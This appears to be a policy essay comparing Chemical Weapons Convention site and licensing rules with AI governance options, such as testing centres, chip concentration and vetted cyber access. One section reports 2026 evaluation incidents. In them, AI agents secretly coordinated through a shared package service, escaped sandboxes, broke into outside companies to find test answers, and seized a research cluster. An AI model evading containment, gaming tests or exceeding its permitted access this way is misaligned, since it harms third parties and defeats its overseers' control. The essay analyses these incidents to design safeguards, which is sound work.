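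These limits would make the facility very poorly suited to producing a large stock of weapons. Even if every batch filled all 500 litres with finished agent, which no real reaction would do, the facility would make roughly half a tonne at a time and reach the country's yearly cap after two batches. Making 5,000 tonnes, the stock that the United States and the Soviet Union each planned to keep under their 1990 agreement, would take 10,000 batches, or 27 years at one batch a day. A government that wanted an arsenal would have to build another plant, which other countries might notice. Inspectors can also check the size of a vessel on their first visit without judging anyone's intentions.

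Paragraph 10 allows one extra site for protective work, and paragraph 11 allows sites for research, medicine and pharmaceuticals. Each of these sites needs government approval and may make up to 10 kilograms a year. Paragraph 12 allows small laboratories to make less than 100 grams a year for the same civilian purposes. Part VI sets no maximum number of civilian sites, and its vessel limits apply only to the main facility.

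Before a new declared site starts work, the government must agree with the OPCW on how inspectors will operate there, and must give it the location and detailed plans at least 180 days ahead. The OPCW can't veto the choice of site. The site rules cover only production, so a company that tests detectors can hold and use nerve agent on its own premises if its government allows it.

At the end of 2024 the OPCW counted 28 declarable Schedule 1 facilities in 24 States Parties, so at most four of those states had more than one. The legal meaning of "single" is loose, but most governments that declare any production come close to the literal meaning. The count leaves out the small laboratories, so the OPCW doesn't know how many places make these chemicals. The number of states seems stable, since 24 had declared planned Schedule 1 activities for 2026 by the end of March (OPCW, 2026).

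### Porton Down

After Germany's chlorine attacks, the British government opened Porton Down, near Salisbury in southern England, in 1916 to study gas warfare. Britain gave up its chemical weapons programme in the 1950s, and the site has concentrated on defence since then. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, now runs it.

The single small-scale facility shares the site with a separate facility that stores and destroys old chemical weapons, mostly left over from the world wars. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that OPCW inspectors visited both in 2025. One group of specialists can therefore handle nearly all of the country's most dangerous chemicals at one secure site.

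Britain used to have more than one declared site. Two organisations submitted Schedule 1 declarations every year from 1997 to 2009, but only one has done so since 2010. Two of the civilian licence holders are also allowed to produce Schedule 1 chemicals, so at least one of them apparently makes too little to report.

Porton Down's history is a reason not to rely on a government's good intentions. In 1953 Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, died there after scientists put liquid sarin on his arm in an experiment. An inquest jury found in 2004 that he had been unlawfully killed. The experiment had a protective purpose and took place at an approved government site.

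### Why negotiators wanted few sites

A site limit lets inspectors recognise a violation without asking about purpose. If they find five kilograms of freshly made sarin at an undeclared site, the state has broken the treaty, whatever the chemists say they were doing. A government with only a few sites also has fewer stores to guard and less equipment it could quickly turn to making weapons.

Drug companies, which got the first exception for nitrogen mustard, were the main difficulty, because a company can't easily run a sterile production line inside a military laboratory. University chemists also had a good case. A scientist who needs a few milligrams would probably give up an experiment rather than move it to a defence site, and inspectors would learn little by visiting every laboratory working at that scale.

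The stricter limits on protective work make sense, because a defence laboratory has the trained staff to switch to making weapons and works for a government that might want them.

### Versions for AI

A national testing centre would be the closest equivalent to the single small-scale facility. One government laboratory would run every test that needs the banned capability, on computers it controls. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, might grow into such a centre, but companies currently also test their own models and hire contractors to help. Developers need to test a model many times during training and would object to sending each version to a government building, so they would ask for the sort of exception drug companies got. Exempt chemical sites make small amounts, but exempt AI sites would hold the strongest models, so the exception could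 easily cover more of the danger than the rule.

A hosted model stays on its owner's computers, and licensed users send it requests over a network. The host can record what people ask and cut off a user at once, and nobody else has a copy to lose. A chemical laboratory that tested other companies' gas masks without shipping them any agent would work in much the same way. Hosting adds little expense because most companies already sell access to their best models this way. But it controls only where the weights are, and a model that can use other computers may have effects anywhere.

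Governments could also gather the chips. Under Article V of the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored site. A country couldn't spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor, and the treaty's technical body could order it to use fewer sites. Owners would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

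Scher and colleagues favour using only a few sites because inspectors can watch a few more easily than many, and because other countries could quickly disable the chips if a government broke the agreement and rushed to build superintelligence. They cite the 97 chemical weapons factories that states declared under the Convention as one precedent. The Convention's small-scale facility seems a better precedent, because the factories had to be destroyed or converted, whereas the data centres would stay open.

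Finding the chips would be the hard part. The draft says intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. It also suggests a staged version, in which the largest centres would have 10 days to comply and those above 10,000 chips another 30, though this would give a dishonest government more time to hide the rest. The chips may need to be gathered only temporarily. The draft relies on an estimate that secure monitoring features inside the chips would take two to five years to develop, after which inspectors might be able to check chips wherever they are.

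### One developer for the world

The most concentrated version allows only one organisation to build advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility and a worldwide ban on large training runs by anyone else. It suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which later draft treaties also used, and would have cloud companies enforce it. Developers of narrow AI, such as medical tools, could continue their work.

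MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, and try to build safer designs that were equally capable. They would move to more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe, and would stop if they couldn't prove this. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results. The facility would be cut off from the internet, and staff would work in separate groups and accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. The paper suggests Singapore as a possible location because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

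The authors don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. They do acknowledge that many research groups trying different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They also worry that a method developed for safety reasons, which gets the same ability from a smaller model, could leak and make the largest models elsewhere much stronger. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which they accept would be harder to secure.

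Later proposals keep the central project but change its purpose. MAGIC would start alongside the ban, whereas Scher and colleagues list a carefully run global project among the possible conditions for ending their ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also treats a global project as a way to exit a restrictive treaty, and finds that a joint project would reduce the risks only indirectly, by freeing resources for safety research.

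*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a large project run by the American government, its allies and Western companies, with the European physics laboratory CERN as one of its models. It rejects a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. That would put the work in one place to win a race, which is nearly the opposite of MAGIC's aim.

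### The 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could break into software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what they could do. The models worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had a limited connection to the internet.

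According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately used the package service to leave each other messages and then to send requests to the outside world. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find the answers to their test. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

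Staff had seen warning signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led responders to the board and that the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response hadn't understood what the message board was for, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

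OpenAI has since locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. It is also building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more computing power on monitors that read the models' written reasoning. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The visit was a sort of site inspection, but it depended on the company's consent and came after the damage was done.

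The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network, and that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

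The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest identified the targets as real and continued. Another concluded that it must still be in a simulation and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The newest stopped unprompted, but only after breaking into a company's application. Anthropic cautions that three cases are too few to establish a trend. It halted its cyber tests the day it found the first suspicious records, and it promises continuous monitoring and stricter checks on contractors.

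The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing before it contacted them in July. With six such runs among 141,006, an inspector who read 1,000 records chosen at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of them. A site that runs tests on this scale therefore needs software to check every record during the tests.

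### What a site rule would have changed

Almost any likely exemption would permit the tests' purpose, and the tests ran on the developers' or their contractor's computers. The table covers each site rule on its own, without an accompanying ban on training such models.

| Site rule | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| National testing centre | Might have helped, if the centre kept every test on separate services | Might have helped, if the centre checked the internet connection itself |
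| Hosted model | No effect, since the agents did the damage from OpenAI's systems | No effect, for the same reason |
| Chips in monitored sites | Probably no effect, since running a test would look like ordinary use | Probably no effect, for the same reason |
| One developer on an isolated network | Would have blocked the route, if no service inside had a connection | Would have blocked the route |

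Gathering tests in one building could make an accident like OpenAI's worse. OpenAI's sandboxes were separate, but they shared a package service, which let agents on different tasks combine their discoveries. A national centre would have strong financial reasons to share services among all the companies that used it.

An isolated network offers the best protection, but people using one still need to bring in software and take out results. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, and it probably got there on a USB drive. Isolation also makes tests less realistic, and Anthropic wants developers to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

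Part VI limits the equipment inside the main chemical facility as well as the number of facilities, and drafters of an AI rule should copy this. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had mostly used enormous amounts of computing on tasks they couldn't solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A limit on computing for each run, similar to the limit on vessel size, would have ended many of those attempts earlier. However, a tester who stops early may underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

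A licence for a test site could therefore include these conditions:

- Somebody who did not build the test environment checks, before each series of tests, that nothing inside it can reach the internet, including shared services.
- Separate tests share no service on which an agent can store data.
- Each run has a limit on computing, and the agent has a way to report that it cannot finish.
- When an alarm shows that agents have left their assigned environment, testing stops until a person outside the test team approves a restart.

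The last condition deals with the decision of 27 June, when staff let a test continue after a correct alarm. Requiring staff to stop a test after an alarm is likely to cause some unnecessary stops, but these do less harm than a break-in at another company.

### One target and few owners

Whether concentration makes theft more likely depends on what the sites hold. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Suppose that ten sites each hold the same weights, and that each independently has a 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year. The chance of a theft from at least one site is 9.6%, so a single site would be safer even if its own risk were 9%. This is a good argument for hosting only one copy of a dangerous model, and one of the few respects in which the case for concentration is stronger for AI than for chemistry.

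The argument is weaker if the sites hold different models. A project like MAGIC would keep the world's best systems and the knowledge of how to build them in one place. Every capable intelligence agency would try to get in, so the risk at that site might well rise more than ninefold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

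MAGIC answers that motivated governments can keep secrets, and cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people. This is a poor example. The project hid its existence from the public fairly well, but it failed to keep its most important design from the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 was essentially a copy.

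Concentrating the work at one site also gives power to whoever runs it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. To stop governments from abusing centralised chips and monitoring, Scher and colleagues suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness.

The Convention avoids much of this problem by letting each country run its own facility. No government has to ask a rival for nerve agent to test its masks, and the OPCW inspects the facilities but does not run them. *Taking control* (2023), which also backs MAGIC, proposes that the consortium both develop advanced AI and stop others from developing it illegally. This would give the consortium an interest in finding its competitors dangerous, and no outside inspector would check its work. If states create a joint developer,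 a separate body should inspect it.

For a single banned capability, a national centre in each country is more realistic than one developer for the world. Each centre would still be a target, and a government could misuse its own. Most countries would probably not build one, just as about seven in eight members of the Convention declare no Schedule 1 facility. Those countries would need access to a model hosted by another country, and the host would decide whether their hospitals and defenders got it.

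## Licensing organisations and people

Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a declared Schedule 1 site to be "approved by the State Party", but it doesn't specify what officials must ask an applicant, how long an approval lasts or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Each government decides these matters for itself, and Britain, Australia and the United States have done so differently. Most AI licensing so far is done by companies, which choose their own customers.

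### Britain's licence

The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* requires a licence to make, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical for a permitted purpose. Unlicensed work carries only a fine. Making a chemical weapon is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, so prosecutors can act against a careless laboratory without proving that it intended to make one.

According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, applicants must tell the National Authority, an office in the department, which chemical they want, why, how much, where they will keep it and who will supply it. Officials check that the type and quantity fit the purpose. They then visit the laboratory with experts from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs Porton Down, and interview the staff. A police counter-terrorism adviser reviews the security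 of the building and its personnel. The licence states the purpose and the maximum quantity the site may hold at any one time. The holder must keep records for officials to inspect, and must send them a copy within 14 days of the licence's expiry.

The British list of licensed chemicals adds to the Convention's by including salts, mirror-image forms and versions with heavier atoms for many entries, so a chemist can't avoid the licence by swapping ordinary hydrogen for a heavier kind. An AI licence would need a similar rule for compressed or slightly retrained copies of a model.

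Some materials need no licence. The UK National Authority's *CWC Schedule 1 Licensing Regime* (2025) exempts:

- authorised medicines that contain salts of the nitrogen mustard HN2
- saxitoxin for shellfish testing, including related research and comparisons between laboratories
- ricin that is inactivated or permanently bound to test plates
- medical and environmental samples with no visible contamination

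Under Britain's saxitoxin exemption, shellfish testing counts as a permitted purpose. None of the exemptions covers production. Those for the cancer drug and saxitoxin apply only to quantities that fit the use, so a company could not use them to stockpile.

Britain also had to provide for laboratories that already held these chemicals when the law changed. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Chemical Weapons Guide* describes an "Interim Open General Licence" that took effect with the Act in September 1996. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, without individual applications, so this one probably let existing work continue while officials set up the permanent system. A ban on an AI capability would need something similar, since hospitals and security firms may already depend on that capability when the ban begins.

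The minister may grant a licence on such terms "as he thinks fit" and may change or revoke it by sending a notice. Rejected applicants once had a formal right of appeal, but the Department of Energy and Climate Change abolished it in *The Chemical Weapons (Licence Appeal Provisions) (Revocation) (No. 2) Order 2013* (2013), predicting no impact on the private or voluntary sectors. An applicant can still ask a court whether the minister acted lawfully, but the court would not normally decide for itself whether the applicant deserves a licence. Losing the right of appeal has probably done little harm in a country where only 11 organisations held the civilian licences in 2025. It would matter much more if thousands of security firms needed a licence to stay in business.

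Most of the people who pose a danger never apply for a licence. Ian Davison, a white supremacist, was jailed in 2010 after making ricin at home. Mohammed Ali was jailed in 2015 for trying to buy ricin online from a seller who was really an FBI agent. Neither man had a licence. Licensing gives the government a record of honest users, which makes unlicensed holders easier to prosecute, but the police still have to find them.

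### Australia's yearly permit

Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as Parliament passed it, requires each facility to have a new permit every year. An official called the Controller reviews the application and sends a recommendation to the minister, who decides. A laboratory needs no permit if it keeps to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, makes none itself and works only on research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.

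The Act enforces the Convention's one-tonne cap by barring the minister from granting permits that would together let the country's facilities exceed a tonne, either over the year or at any one time. Officials should therefore catch an overrun when they add up the permits, before anyone makes the chemical. An AI office could apply a fixed national allowance of chips in the same way. The total leaves out laboratories too small to need a permit, a gap much like the Convention's own.

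Applicants have more rights than in Britain. The minister must send written reasons within 30 days for a refusal, a condition, a change or a revocation, and the applicant can ask an independent tribunal to review the decision. If the office is late in deciding on a renewal, the old permit stays in force. However, the Controller can set a deadline for more information, and if the applicant misses it, the application counts as withdrawn. Withdrawals aren't on the list of decisions the tribunal can review, so an official could try to avoid defending a refusal by setting a series of short deadlines.

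The minister may revoke a permit if the holder commits one of several listed offences or breaks a condition, but not on suspicion alone. The minister can, however, change the permit's terms or decline to renew it. These rules are reasonable for a laboratory because inspectors can count its stock. A licence for a dangerous AI model would also need a power to suspend access for a few days during an investigation, because a user could do a lot of damage before anyone proved a breach.

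Government laboratories need permits too, but the Act rules out prosecuting the government itself. A private operator who fails to keep records or report on the site can go to prison for up to two years.

### Approval by silence in the United States

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the rules for private companies. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals* bars companies from making these chemicals for protective purposes, which leaves that production to the government.

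A company that plans to make more than 100 grams a year for research or medicine must send BIS a detailed description of its site at least 200 days before it starts. The site then counts as approved unless BIS objects within 30 days. Companies like this rule because officials can't delay them by doing nothing, but it means a site can be approved without anyone reading its description. The risk is acceptable in chemistry because at least 170 more days pass before production, and the site faces an initial inspection within 200 days of the declaration. Access to an AI model can begin within minutes of approval, so an AI licence application should count as refused if the regulator doesn't respond.

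A laboratory that makes 100 grams or less needs no approval from BIS. The looser rules in American law therefore apply to small producers, while those in Australian law apply to small users who make nothing.

| | Britain | Australia (1994 Act) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National Authority, for the minister | Minister, on the Controller's recommendation | BIS |
| Laboratory that makes 50 g for research | Needs a licence | Needs a permit | Needs no approval |
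| Laboratory that buys 50 g at home for research | Needs a licence unless an exemption applies | Needs no permit | Needs no approval |
| Office doesn't answer a new application | No licence | No permit | Approved after 30 days |
| Formal challenge | Court review of legality | Tribunal review of refusals, conditions and revocations | Hearing on civil penalties |
| Longest prison term for a paperwork offence | 2 years, for lying to get a licence | 2 years, for not keeping records or reporting | 1 year, for wilful record or inspection offences |

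Under BIS's *Enforcement* rules, BIS investigates, but the State Department issues the charge. The proposed penalty becomes final unless the accused asks for a hearing before an administrative law judge within 15 business days. The dollar amounts in those rules are out of date. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* gives current maximums of $48,119 for obstructing an inspection, with each day a separate violation, and $9,624 for failing to keep or send in records. Unlawfully importing a Schedule 1 chemical can bring a civil penalty of $377,700 or, for a wilful offender, ten years in prison. Someone who kills a person by using a chemical weapon can face the death penalty.

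A maximum penalty of $9,624 deters a university laboratory, but a large AI company could treat it as a minor expense. The threat of losing its licence would deter such a company more, provided the office were willing to revoke it.

### States without a law

All of this depends on a country having a law that implements the Convention. According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of 193 States Parties had reported such a law by 31 July 2025, but only 130 had laws covering all the "initial measures", a minimum set that includes definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on scheduled chemicals and a National Authority. Another 36 had partial laws and 27 had reported none, 28 years after the Convention took effect.

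The figures come from the governments themselves. In 2025, 136 states answered the yearly request for updates, and the OPCW generally left the others' status unchanged. Of the 27 states without a reported law, nine replied. Some governments described less complete laws than they had in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The reports also give little evidence of whether the laws are enforced. Setting up a National Authority is much easier, and all but one of the states have done so.

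The OPCW helps by reviewing draft laws, pairing experienced National Authorities with newer ones and inviting legislators to The Hague. Progress is slow because a country with no chemical industry has few reasons to spend parliamentary time on the subject.

The gap left by countries without laws is tolerable for nerve agents because the equipment, ingredients and skill needed to make them are scarce in most of those countries. But a person in any of them could log on to an AI model hosted elsewhere. An AI treaty could address this by putting the main duty on the country where the model runs and letting hosts accept foreign users only from states that have made misuse a crime. That would give governments a practical reason to pass such a law. It would also shut out honest defenders in countries that haven't passed one, which are often the countries with the weakest computer security.

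### OpenAI's vetted access

A company, OpenAI, runs the largest licensing scheme for a dangerous AI capability. It announced the scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for computer security. OpenAI's public models refuse many requests that an attacker might make, including some that defenders need to make, and approved users get fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them, with plans for thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

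The scheme is now part of a product called Daybreak. It has two tiers, Blue and Red, and OpenAI's help page sets out what users in each tier can use.

| | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application | Individuals, organisations and governments | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Code review and patching | Studying malware, responding to break-ins | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, vulnerability research |
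| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except inside an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI introduced the Red tier's GPT-5.6-Cyber shortly after slowing work on Astra because of that model's cyber abilities.

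OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. A purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for their own customers. These conditions are similar to the purpose and no-retransfer rules for Schedule 1 chemicals, but the scheme has no equivalent of the cap on quantity.

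Approval changes the model's behaviour only once an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In most of the newer products, the user also has to switch it on for the request. This is a good design because it leaves a record of when someone chose to use the licensed version. Daybreak approval doesn't entitle a customer to "Zero Data Retention", a separate arrangement that limits the records OpenAI keeps.

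*OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which relays trade press reports, states that "thousands" of security professionals were taking part by November 2026. It also describes extra safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber, including closer monitoring and a rule that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request looks risky.

OpenAI's help page gives no procedure for withdrawing access and no way to appeal against a refusal. People whose defensive requests are blocked can write to customer support. OpenAI can also end someone's access by changing the requirements. For example, it gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to adopt stronger account security.

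Governments take part in the scheme mostly as customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and national bodies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine. Its reported results suggest that the need is real. Reviewers in Europe used several frontier models, some through Daybreak, to search 27 software projects, and the maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. The Polish team helped fix a router flaw that attackers were already using. OpenAI chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how often the tools fail.

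### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic separates its customers mainly by model, selling its Fable models to the public and keeping its Mythos models for organisations it selects. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

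A group of that size is much closer to Britain's 11 licence holders than Daybreak is. A company can get to know fifty customers, but with thousands it has to rely on documents and automated checks. The drawback is that a small hospital or a freelance researcher can't use the model directly, and benefits only when a selected organisation finds and repairs a flaw in software they share.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes don't cover the companies themselves. In chemistry, producers need a licence as well as users, but neither company needs anyone's permission to run its strongest models without safeguards. The 2026 break-ins came from the developers' own evaluations, so vetting customers more carefully would not have prevented them. A public licensing system should therefore start by licensing whoever holds the model weights.

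### The EU's exception for police cameras

Governments have begun to write exceptions of their own, and the most detailed one concerns face recognition. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time, for example with cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list. The ban has exceptions for three purposes:

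- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of terrorism
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and it may allow fewer of them or none. The police must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected.

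The police must also report each use to two national regulators, which send yearly reports to the European Commission. The Commission then publishes combined figures without sensitive operational details.

The judge approves one use at a time, whereas a British chemical licence lets a laboratory work for a set period. Approving each use gives much better control but works only when uses are rare. A security team that sends a model thousands of requests a day couldn't take each one to a judge, but it could ask for approval of each network it wanted to test.

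The emergency route is the most likely weak point. If police learned that judges almost always approve emergency searches afterwards, they could treat every search as urgent. The yearly figures should include how many uses began without permission and how many of those a judge later rejected. Fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all, so a police force that breaks the rule may face no financial penalty.

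### Britain's power to authorise testing of image generators

In Britain, creating a sexual image of a child is a crime even if a computer generates it and no real child appears in it. The legal defences are narrow and mostly serve the police and similar bodies. A developer that tested whether its AI model could produce such images would therefore risk committing the crime each time the test succeeded.

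In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for the ability to produce sexual images of children, extreme pornography, and intimate images of people without their consent. The bill also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children. Together, the two provisions ban a kind of AI tool but exempt testers, which is very close to the structure of the Schedule 1 rules.

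The testing clause only empowers ministers to make regulations setting out who may test and on what conditions, so a charity can't rely on it until they do. The regulations will have to settle how testers store or destroy the images they produce, and the government said it would bring in experts to help with this and with protecting testers' wellbeing. Deletion is probably the right default, as with the toxic molecules in the drug-design experiment.

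### Who decides, and who can object

| | British chemical licence | OpenAI's Daybreak | EU police exception | British testing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A ministry | The seller | A judge or independent authority | Ministers, by regulation |
| What they approve | A site, a chemical and an amount | A person or an organisation | One use | Testers, for a type of test |
| Criteria | Purpose, quantity, security | Identity, risk, use, benefit to security | Necessity for a listed purpose | Left to the regulations |
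| Appeal | Court review only | None published | Under national law | Left to the regulations |
| Ending access | Notice from the minister | At the seller's decision | Permission is limited in time and a refusal ends the use | Left to the regulations |
| Penalty | Fine, or prison for lying | Loss of access | Fines, if the country applies them to police | Ordinary criminal law outside the authorisation |

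A company can cut off a dishonest customer faster than any government, but it can't fine or jail anybody. A user who loses an account can also try another company. Governments could make it an offence to lie on an application for licensed AI access, as Britain does for Schedule 1 chemicals. They could also require companies to tell each other, through a public office, whose access they have withdrawn for abuse. Anyone listed would need a right to see and contest the entry, since a mistake could end a career in security.

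### Stolen and shared accounts

A stolen chemical licence is of little use by itself, because the thief would still have to take the chemical. An AI licence usually amounts to an account, so anyone who can log in can use the capabilities it covers. In December 2024 Microsoft filed a lawsuit accusing a group of using customers' stolen access keys to produce harmful images with OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers, and of selling that access to others.

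OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. OpenAI also disables passwords and text-message codes for their accounts. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber can connect only from listed internet addresses. These measures should stop most people who try to steal access remotely, but they don't stop an employee from lending out a key or misusing the access personally.

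Organisations are harder to check than individuals, because OpenAI approves the organisation and an administrator there decides which employees get access. The British system is stricter, since a police adviser looks at how a site vets its staff and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero requires licence holders to report any change of circumstances. An AI licence could require a current list of named users and same-day removal of anyone who leaves. Licensing offices could then compare the list with the login records without reading users' prompts.

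### Defenders without access

Strict checks also exclude people who should have access. The Vanguard USA mentions complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is partly fair, because an independent researcher can't apply for Red, and Blue on its own doesn't loosen the safeguards on Astra. But if anyone could get the strongest tools by claiming to be a researcher, access wouldn't be restricted.

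Money is another barrier. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. This should help hospitals and water companies that couldn't otherwise afford the tools, but it also gives OpenAI a great deal of influence over which defenders become well equipped.

Licensing offices could help small applicants by letting a trusted body vouch for them. A national cyber agency that has worked with a freelancer for years knows more about that person than an identity check can show. The agency could lose the right to vouch for others if the freelancer turned out to be an attacker. Another option is to exempt narrow uses, as Britain does for shellfish tests. A small firm that wanted to search only its own code might just need to prove that it owned the code.

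### Sellers that judge their own customers

OpenAI has reason to approve customers carefully, since an attack by a Daybreak customer would damage its reputation. It also earns money from approvals and could gain from refusing a competitor. Outsiders can't tell how well it balances these interests, because they don't see the applications it accepts or rejects. The American chemical rules partly separate such roles by letting one department investigate and another bring the charge.

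In a workable division for AI, the company would handle identity checks and daily monitoring, since it has the staff and the records. A public office would write the criteria, examine a random sample of approvals and refusals each year, and hear appeals. Australia's 30-day deadline for written reasons would be a sensible minimum, though a defender under attack needs an answer within hours. The company should keep the power to suspend a user immediately, and the office should review the suspension afterwards.

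The office needs technical staff to assess applicants. In Britain, the experts who assess chemical applicants come from the government laboratory that holds the country's main stock, which is practical with so few applicants. This arrangement would be more awkward in AI, because a government agency that used the strongest cyber model itself might prefer to keep others from having it.

### Governments that want a model to themselves

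A government could go further and press a developer in its territory to supply nobody else. It might argue that a model that finds flaws in foreign networks is more useful if kept secret. Few countries could build their own version of the strongest AI models, whereas each party to the Convention can make its own nerve agent and has a right under Article X to take part in exchanges of protective equipment and knowledge.

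The government bodies that OpenAI names as users belong to NATO, the EU or Ukraine. That is a natural choice for an American company, but a treaty needs support from countries outside that group, which would have little reason to ban a capability for themselves while their rivals kept it under licence.

The treaty could require host countries to judge applications from any member by the same published criteria, and to send the reasons for any refusal to the treaty body. Hosts would still refuse a rival's intelligence service and would probably give vague reasons, as governments usually do when security is involved. A rule limited to hospitals, utilities and public cyber-defence teams has a better chance of working, because refusing them is harder to justify. A host could also run the model on an applicant's software and report the flaws it finds, without letting the applicant use the model.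 Some governments would reject this too, because the host would learn about their weaknesses before they did.

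## Declaring activity and notifying transfers

A government that approves a Schedule 1 site must report on it to the OPCW before work begins, before each new year and after each year ends. Before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border, the governments on both sides must report the shipment. Apart from inspections, these reports are the OPCW's main source of information about lawful work with nerve agents.

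### The calendar in Part VI

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the deadlines and the required contents. The OPCW puts the two yearly deadlines at 2 October and 31 March.

| Deadline | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days before a new site starts work | Initial declaration | Location and detailed technical description, plus a list of equipment and diagrams for the main facility |
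| 180 days before a change to the site | Notice of the change | What will differ from the initial declaration |
| 90 days before each year | Forecast | Each chemical the site expects to make, the quantity, the purpose and any planned changes to the site |
| 30 days before a shipment abroad | Notice from both the sending and the receiving state | The planned transfer |
| 90 days after each year | Report on each site | Production, use, shipments and stocks of each chemical |
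| 90 days after each year | Report on transfers | Each chemical, quantity, recipient and purpose |

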